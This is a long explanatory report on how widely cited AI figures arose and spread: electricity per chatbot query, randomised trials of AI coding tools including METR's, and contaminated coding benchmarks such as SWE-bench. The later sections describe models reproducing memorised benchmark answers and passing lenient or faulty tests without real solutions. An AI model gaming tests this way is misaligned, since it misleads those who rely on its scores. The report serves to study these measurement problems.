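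De Vries drew cautious conclusions from it. If Google added a chatbot to every search, its AI could in the worst case use 29.2 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) a year, about as much electricity as Ireland. De Vries thought this unlikely, partly because the servers would cost about $100 billion and Nvidia couldn't make them quickly enough. He based a "more pragmatic" forecast on server sales, calculating that the servers Nvidia might ship in 2027 could use 85 to 134 TWh a year. Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* reported that forecast in the week the commentary came out.

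### From "at most" to a fact

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, picked up the comparison in January 2024. Its report *Electricity 2024* (IEA, 2024) gives 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request without the words "at most". It then estimates that answering Google's 9 billion daily searches this way would take almost 10 TWh of "additional electricity" a year. That is slightly wrong even on the IEA's own numbers:

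9 billion × 2.9 Wh × 365 = 9.5 TWh

9 billion × (2.9 − 0.3) Wh × 365 = 8.5 TWh

The first result is the total electricity use, and the second is the increase. S&P Global quoted the IEA's sentence the same month, and Trindade Pereira (2025) repeated the 10 TWh figure for Euronews more than a year later.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs opened its May 2024 forecast, *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand*, with the tenfold ratio and wrote that "in that difference lies a coming sea change" in how the world uses power. It attributed the 2.9 Wh figure to the IEA. The bank expected AI to add about 200 TWh a year to data centres' consumption by 2030. Moving every Google search to ChatGPT would add only about a twentieth of that, so the difference between a search and a query cannot explain much of the forecast.

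Two weeks later the ratio appeared among the key messages of *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a report from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for US power companies. The report describes the ratio as an estimate, but the press release, EPRI (2024), omits this and states that AI queries "require approximately ten times the electricity" of traditional searches. Axios' *AI data center demand poised to juice U.S. power needs* (2024) called the ratio a "stunning stat" that EPRI "finds", and Euronews also credited EPRI, though EPRI had only repeated the number. The same thing happened with Europol and the 90% prediction.

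Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles from an April 2025 Google News search for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold ratio, while only five included a caution about such numbers. Some of the articles were probably published before Epoch AI's recalculation, so their writers could not have known about it, but the Euronews article came out a month after it.

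The ratio's influence on policy is harder to trace. Lagarde's speech of April 2025 cites de Vries as well as Toner-Rodgers, but no known law or regulation seems to depend on the ratio. A research report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) instead took its forecast, that data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028, from a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) already used a much lower figure of 0.2 Wh per chatbot request.

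### Newer figures for a text query

Epoch AI estimated that a typical query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, used about 0.3 Wh. A model performs about two calculations per token for each parameter it uses, and Epoch AI assumed 100 billion parameters in use and an answer of 500 tokens:

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ calculations

Nvidia's H100, a newer chip than the A100, can do that in about a tenth of a second at top speed. Chips that serve chatbots reach perhaps 10% of top speed, so the answer takes about one second of a chip's time. With its share of the server and the cooling, each chip can draw 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed 70% of that:

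1,500 W × 0.7 × 1 second = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 Wh

This is still an estimate, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's size. Epoch AI acknowledged that other assumptions could put the figure between 0.1 and 4 Wh, a range that includes de Vries's figure. Longer inputs also use more electricity. A query with a magazine article attached might take 2.5 Wh, and one with 200 pages attached almost 40 Wh.

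The first detailed measurement from a large AI company came from Google that August. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this and the rest of the server used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02 Wh. Counting only the chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh.

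The 0.3 Wh figure for a ChatGPT query matches Google's 2009 figure for a search. The search figure is too old to show that the two use the same amount of electricity today, but the ratio of ten is no longer justified for an ordinary question.

But de Vries's estimate may have been reasonable for its time. Google reported that its median prompt had become 33 times more efficient in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, noted that this was in the same range as the older estimates. Gemini and ChatGPT are different products, so this doesn't prove de Vries right, but it makes 2.9 Wh look less absurd for early 2023 than it would for today.

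### Reasoning models and agents

Short chatbot questions are also less representative of how people use AI than they were in 2023. Reasoning models generate a lot of intermediate text before they answer. Agents call a model repeatedly, feeding the results of one step into the next.

In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie reviews the benchmark results in the IEA's 2026 report on AI. A medium-length text query used about 0.05 Wh on the chips, while agent tasks that involved reasoning used up to tens of watt-hours. Cooling and other equipment could double those numbers. The IEA's tests of agents involved only four to six calls to a model, so an agent that works on a problem for hours could use far more.

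| Source | Energy per query | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | At most 2.9 Wh | ChatGPT in early 2023, without cooling |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 Wh | Typical text query to GPT-4o, estimated |
| Elsworth and colleagues, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt to Gemini, measured |
| Ritchie, from IEA figures, 2026 | About 100 Wh | Demanding agent task, with overheads |

At 100 Wh, one agent task uses over 300 times as much electricity as a search did in 2009. Ritchie estimates that someone who gives an agent 24 such tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, about 7% of the average American's daily electricity use. A hundred ordinary chatbot questions use about as much as the average American does in a minute.

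### What the companies leave out

Google's figure covers only text prompts and excludes training, users' devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide, puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

The median is a fair way to describe a typical prompt because, as Elsworth and colleagues explain, a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which would pull an average upwards. But to work out Gemini's total consumption, an outsider would need the average and the number of prompts, and Google published neither. Google also calculated the median in an unusual way. It ranked its models by their average energy per prompt, then reported the average for whichever model handled the middle prompt. Part of the 33-fold improvement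 could therefore have come from moving that prompt to a smaller model.

Google's carbon figure looks better than its electricity figure because Google deducts emissions for the clean energy it buys. Without that deduction, the emissions from the electricity would be more than three times as high.

OpenAI has disclosed much less. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Mytton, *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*). He did not explain what counted as a query or how the energy was measured. The figure is believable because it is close to the other estimates, but nobody outside the company can check it. Most other developers had published no energy figures. Luccioni and colleagues examined the 20 most popular models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and found that 84% of the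 usage went to models with no environmental disclosure.

### Five cars and a thousandfold error

An older claim, that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes, went wrong in a similar way. It comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which estimated emissions from several kinds of AI training. The estimates ranged from about 12 kilograms of carbon dioxide to 284 tonnes. The five-cars claim is based on the largest, which was for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries a huge number of designs to find the best one. One of the authors posted a table containing that estimate on Twitter, news outlets picked it up, and it became known as the carbon footprint of training "an AI model". Nine of Luccioni's 100 articles repeated it.

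The estimate was also much too high for the search itself, which Google researchers had run. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated that the real emissions were about 88 times lower, because Google's hardware and data centres were more efficient than Strubell and colleagues had assumed and the search had used a small version of the model. Google had an interest in a low number, but Patterson and colleagues had access to company records that outsiders lacked.

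Emissions from training the largest models have since exceeded even the mistaken five-cars estimate. Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, report that training Meta's Llama 3 family emitted 11,390 tonnes, about 40 times that estimate.

Some published figures for water use have also been wrong. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had planned in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Hao corrected the comparison after the blogger Andy Masley challenged it. The error came from confusing litres with cubic metres, which alone can inflate a figure 1,000-fold.

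### Why the total is a separate question

Some people treat the low figures for a chatbot query as proof that AI's electricity use is nothing to worry about. This doesn't follow, because the total depends on every kind of task:

total = (number of tasks of each kind × energy per task), added up over all kinds

The energy used by a simple text query can fall while total energy use rises, if people send more queries or switch to more demanding tasks. De Vries warned in 2023 that greater efficiency could increase demand.

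Text queries seem to account for a small part of AI's electricity use. Ritchie repeats a calculation from the IEA's report that assumes 10 billion queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each. That would be 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. At de Vries's 2.9 Wh, the share would be about 7%. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly where the rest goes, but Ritchie suggests training, video generation, and AI built into search results, social media and office software.

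Data centres' total electricity use is growing quickly. It reached 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA projected that the total would reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The share is much higher in some places. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and they could use 39% to 57% of Virginia's by 2030, according to Blanford's EPRI brief, *Powering Intelligence*.

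Most of the prominent forecasts never depended on the energy of a query, even when their authors quoted it.

| Forecast | Result | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2024 | Almost 10 TWh a year if ChatGPT handled every Google search | Energy per query |
| De Vries, 2023 | 85–134 TWh a year from servers shipped in 2027 | Server shipments |
| IEA, 2024 | AI's use in 2026 at least ten times that of 2023 | Server sales |
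| EPRI, 2024 | 4.6–9.1% of US electricity in 2030 | Growth rates from experts and industry |
| IEA, 2026 | 950 TWh worldwide in 2030 | Server shipments |
| EPRI, 2026 | 9–17% of US electricity in 2030 | Data centres under construction or planned |

*Electricity 2024* compares a ChatGPT query with a search, then explains in the next sentence that server sales are a more comprehensive basis for a forecast. The ratio mattered little to EPRI's projections, which rose by about 60% between its two reports even though the best estimates of the electricity used by a text query fell by about 90%.

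The other methods also have weaknesses. Forecasts based on shipments depend on assumptions about how hard the servers will work and how much cooling they will need. Forecasts based on planned projects require an estimate of how many companies will actually build, and the IEA notes that operators often ask for bigger grid connections than they initially need. So far, some of the early forecasts based on shipments look too low. AI-focused data centres used more electricity in 2025 than de Vries's highest figure for the servers Nvidia might ship in 2027. The comparison is rough because de Vries counted one company's servers from a single year and left out cooling.

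## Whether AI makes programmers faster: trials that did not agree

De Vries had to base the electricity figure on assumptions. The best-known numbers about AI and programming come from randomised trials, which are much better evidence, but their results conflict. In a 2022 trial, programmers with an AI tool finished in 55.8% less time than those without it. In a 2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Both trials were sound, and both teams of researchers explained the limits of their findings, but many of the people who repeated the numbers left those limits out.

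### The Copilot trials

In June 2022 GitHub, a code-hosting service that Microsoft owns, publicly released Copilot, a tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers online in the weeks before the release and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript, for between $20 and $160 depending on how quickly they finished. A programmer counted as finished when their code passed 12 automatic tests, which they could read beforehand.

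About three-quarters of the participants finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it:

1 − 71.17 / 160.89 = 55.8%

The paper's "55.8% faster" means that the Copilot group took 55.8% less time, so it worked about 2.3 times as fast. Peng and colleagues confused this cut in time with a gain in speed when they considered what "a 55.8% increase in productivity" would mean for the US economy. An increase of that size would cut the time for a task by only 36%.

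Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so the trial gave only a rough estimate of the effect's size. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. The authors acknowledged that results might differ for other tasks and that they had not examined code quality.

Four months later, *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic analysis of Copilot, used the result to support a much broader claim. It mentioned the web server, but under the heading "Generative AI redefines developer productivity". According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the result is still central to the early evidence, although every later study of a broader group of programmers has found a smaller effect.

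The largest early field experiment covered 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random subset of its programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results and found that programmers completed 26% more tasks with the tool. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 6% to 46%. The Congressional Research Service cited this study and Toner-Rodgers's in the same note.

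These were real jobs, so the result is a better guide to ordinary work than the toy server task. But Demirer told MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers only analysed the data. Peng (2024) entered the experiments in a public trial registry two years after they began, too late to show what anyone had planned to measure. In a separate trial at Google, engineers were about 21% faster with AI (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024).

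### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published its own trial in July 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to the earlier research. Tasks such as the toy server are artificial, and AI models have probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Studies of real work avoid this problem, but they usually count lines of code or pull requests, which are batches of changes that a programmer submits for review. AI can raise those counts without helping programmers get more done, by writing wordier code or leading them to split their work into smaller batches.

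METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. Because the developers listed the jobs in advance, AI could not inflate the amount of work.

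When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour, reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens. METR then estimated:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without, and AI made the jobs take an estimated 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A simple comparison of the averages gives 34%, but the jobs in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. The 19% estimate corrects for that difference.

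Almost nobody had expected a slowdown, and the developers did not notice it.

| Who made the estimate | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured by the trial | +19% |

People do not always overestimate how much AI tools help, though. Participants in the Copilot trial estimated their productivity gain at 35% on average, far less than the trial measured. It is safer to conclude that programmers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

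Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The evidence counted against six other explanations, including that developers had cheated or barely used the AI. It was unclear for the remaining ten, including that heavy AI users might have been less likely to sign up. With only 246 tasks, METR could not say with much confidence which explanations were right.

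Becker and colleagues say their result does not show that AI was useless in other settings. They thought people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might benefit greatly. They also say the result does not rule out that future models could speed up the same developers, or that better prompting and specialised training could have helped at the time.

### What people made of the 19%

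METR expected people to overgeneralise from the study. In a post about how it had presented the results, METR (2025) said it had considered leading with the developers' poor estimates, which it thought were a more robust finding than the slowdown. But playing down the slowdown would have misled readers if METR's own staff were too optimistic about AI, so METR reported the slowdown prominently and fitted as much context as possible into the title of the main chart.

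Some of the coverage kept that context. Reuters (2025) reported that the developers were experienced and knew the code, and TIME repeated the researchers' warning against generalising. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, suggested that people might be imagining their productivity gains, but he also quoted METR's caveats in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*.

Others generalized the result much further. A commenter on Ruby's post on the forum LessWrong, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, wrote that it "in fact generalizes pretty well" to all but the least competent programmers doing the most standard tasks. The newsletter rkto contrasted the "measured 19% slowdown" with the $725 billion that the largest data-centre companies planned to spend. A trial of 16 people using the tools of early 2025 provides very little evidence about whether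 that spending will pay off.

### The follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
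| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR considered them unreliable and probably too low, because the experiment lacked many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

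METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Timing tasks had become harder too, because a developer could give a task to an AI agent and work on something else while waiting.

Some people soon misread the follow-up as well. They posted that METR had now found an "18% productivity boost", taking the estimate for ten returning developers and ignoring METR's warning that the data were unreliable. Bowley (2026) responded to these posts in *METR's developer productivity research*.

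### How held-back tasks distort the result

A made-up example shows how serious this selection effect can be. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. Six involve code the developer knows thoroughly, and AI slows those slightly, to 2.2 hours each. The other four are routine, and AI cuts them to half an hour each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Effect of AI |
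|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 15.2 | −24% |
| Eight, holding back two routine tasks | 16 | 14.2 | −11% |
| Six, holding back every routine task | 12 | 13.2 | +10% |

AI cuts the time this developer needs by almost a quarter, but the trial could show half that saving or even a slowdown. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would not correct the error, nor would a perfectly fair coin toss, because the toss applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

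Developers can also distort the result after tasks are randomly assigned. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is.

A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much missing tasks and missing developers had distorted METR's data. The overall speedup in the data was about 6%. Adjusting for both raised it to about 20%, but the author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high number and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

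### Who revised the claim

News of the follow-up spread slowly. In *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, the blogger behind Birchtree wrote that the original finding had been "all over the place" but that they had only just discovered the February update. On 24 July 2026, five months after the update, the Chinese portal Sina published the old result under the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which means "writing code with AI reduces developers' efficiency by 19%".

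At least one writer revised the claim. Dubach (2026) published a post in early March, just after the follow-up, that listed the 19% slowdown first among its main points. In a later version, Dubach explained that the slowdown was valid for its original setting but was "not a current verdict on experienced developers generally". METR had no error to correct in the 2025 paper, so there was no retraction to alert everyone else.

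### Felt speed and forecasts of AI research

These trials also matter to people who forecast how fast AI will improve. AI companies employ programmers to build their models, so tools that make those programmers much more productive could speed up AI research. METR studies developers partly for this reason. But the 55.8% was measured with a tool from 2022 and the 19% with tools from early 2025, so neither is a good input for a forecast today.

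Companies often survey their own staff instead of running trials. According to O'Reilly, 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in late 2025 reported a 50% boost in productivity. METR's trial gives reason to doubt self-reported gains like this one.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to get better answers by asking about the value of their work as well as their speed. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The difference makes sense because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. A researcher might quickly build an interactive chart that would once have taken days, without getting much closer to finishing the project.

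Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though that could also have made them too pessimistic. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

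METR now recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people using the tools. It has also analyzed records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that their tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The analysis (METR, 2026) treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because they cover only the tasks that people did with the agent.

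### Coding speed in 2026

More recent studies of agents point towards substantial gains in coding. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company made Claude Code and a new version of Copilot available. Early adopters completed about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain lasted for all four months of the study. The engineers already had older AI tools, so this was on top of any gain from those tools.

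The study was not randomised, and engineers who choose a new tool early may differ from their colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for this by analysing the data as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found no effect at the false date. That makes it less likely that the adopters' output was already growing faster than their colleagues'. But METR's objection to counting pull requests still applies. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also disclose that they work for a company that sells Copilot.

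The gains look smaller in software released than in code written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub users who had adopted AI tools with similar users a year earlier. Programmers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents, saved 180% more batches of code changes but released only 30% more software. The number of new apps in major app marketplaces also rose, but total use of new apps did not rise.

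Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. Their model treats code (X) and human work (H) as poor substitutes for each other in producing finished software (Y). With equal weights, which are only for illustration, one stage of the model looks like this:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also did more of the remaining work.

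Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in records from 718 companies. After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, but the number of jobs they finished did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

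## Contaminated coding tests and the forecasts that used them

Trials of AI tools take months, and by the time the results come out, people have usually moved to newer models. Companies and forecasters therefore rely heavily on benchmarks, which can score a new model within a week or two. For programming, the best known has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because many of the tests were faulty and models had been trained on some of the answers.

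People turn a score on a test like this into a claim about AI's effects in several steps. If a model solves 60% of the problems, they may infer that it could fix 60% of the bugs in a real project, and then that it could do 60% of a programmer's work. A forecaster might extend the trend in scores across successive models to predict when they will reach 100%. Any of these steps can go wrong, because test problems are tidier than real ones, programmers do more than fix bugs, and trends change. If the test is contaminated, the original score is unreliable too.

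### How answers leak and how researchers detect it

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a volunteer fixes a bug in a public software project, and a benchmark designer later turns the bug into a test problem. If an AI company trains its next model on the project's code, including the published fix, the model may reproduce the fix from memory. Developers often delete training text that shares long strings of words with test questions, but this can miss reworded copies.

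Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for indirect signs. One method is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones:

drop = score on old questions − score on new questions

If the two sets are equally hard, the drop shows how much a model gained from having seen the old questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied this method to GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

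Zhang and colleagues also checked that the new problems matched the old ones. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Other people picked out the one new problem from a group of five 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. Two models too old to have seen GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

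Some newer models scored lower on the new problems, by as much as 8%, including nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families. The strongest models, including the leading versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 fell by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised the answers. Zhang and colleagues thought the strongest models had probably seen GSM8k too but could do the maths anyway. They thought so because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no drop, and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

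Another method is to compare a model's results on problems from before and after the date when its training data ends. If the model does much better on the older ones, it may be remembering them. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), the original SWE-bench paper reported that a problem's difficulty did not depend on its date. That was reassuring about the models of 2023, but the same problems can't be used to test later models this way, because those models' training data was collected after all the problems were public. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in software that runs across many computers, checked whether success was related to a bug's date. It also compared 204 successful fixes with the original fixes and found that 44 had no lines in common with the original. It found no strong evidence of memorisation but could not rule it out.

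Researchers can also ask a model for details that it should not be able to give. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench problems and up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. The second figure matters because a model can often guess where a bug is from common ways of organising code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a finer test, in which the model receives a bug description piece by piece, without the code. The test records whether the model can already name the affected file, explain the fix or write out the changed lines.

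### What was wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check whether its solution works and whether it has broken anything else. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contained many unfair problems, so OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

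OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests required a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

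OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500, well above the 5–10% cited in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

Faulty tests make models' scores too low, while leaked answers make them too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, although the model may have solved some of them by lucky guesses.

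OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification code, produced the corrected line and its exact position in the file. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples. OpenAI did not report how many problems each model could recall or how much that recall had raised their scores.

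*BenchChecker* (2026) removed the problems it identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which fell by up to 11.8%. A fall of that size would lower a score of 80% to about 71%. All ten scores fell by more than 20% on problems that take a person one to four hours, and by less than 10% on easier ones. The strongest models in GSM1k probably didn't need to remember school maths, but they seem to have relied more on memory when the problems were hard.

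*Cross-Context Verification* also cites Aleithan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that for 32.67% of successful solutions, the problem's description or comments contained the answer. A model could copy it without having seen the problem in training.

### Would a project accept the solutions?

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than real projects apply. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, but others broke something else or did not fix the problem.

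Maintainers can be strict, so METR also gave them human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer could revise the code after a review. METR thought better instructions could fix many of the problems. It did not test any model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR noted that the result still makes it slightly less surprising that experienced developers had been slower with AI in its trial earlier that year.

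### The replacement had faults too

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

OpenAI counted 200 broken tasks in a partly automated review, which leaves 531 sound ones, or 72.6%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. To pass others, the model would have needed to guess an unstated requirement or remember it.

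*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), published in October, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and made cheating harder. The best systems now solve almost all of the remaining tasks, which suggests that faulty tests had understated their ability. But the solutions were public before developers trained these models, so memorisation could explain part of the result.

Other companies have kept using the old benchmarks with adjustments. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checks its results on three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation and leaves the suspicious problems out of its headline numbers. *SWE Atlas* ran a similar check on its own tasks and found that successful models were writing new code rather than reproducing the original.

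Contamination cannot explain most of the recent progress in coding. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55%, when a group of forecasters made predictions for 2025, to 80.9% at the end of that year. That is a rise of about 26 points, and *BenchChecker*'s estimate would remove only about nine. Models have also improved quickly on tests that are mostly private, such as METR's.

### METR's task-length trend

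METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can do, instead of the share of a fixed set that it can solve. It pays skilled programmers to do software tasks and times them. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which in a simple form is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month within five years.

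The doubling time makes an enormous difference to such a forecast. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours:

167 hours / 110 minutes ≈ 91 ≈ 2^6.5

o3's successors need six and a half doublings to reach that level. That takes until early 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or until mid-2027 if each takes four.

Leaked answers are less of a danger here because only about 15% of METR's tasks are public, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). However, one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned that people overstated the measurements' precision. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher quoted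 by Understanding AI called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

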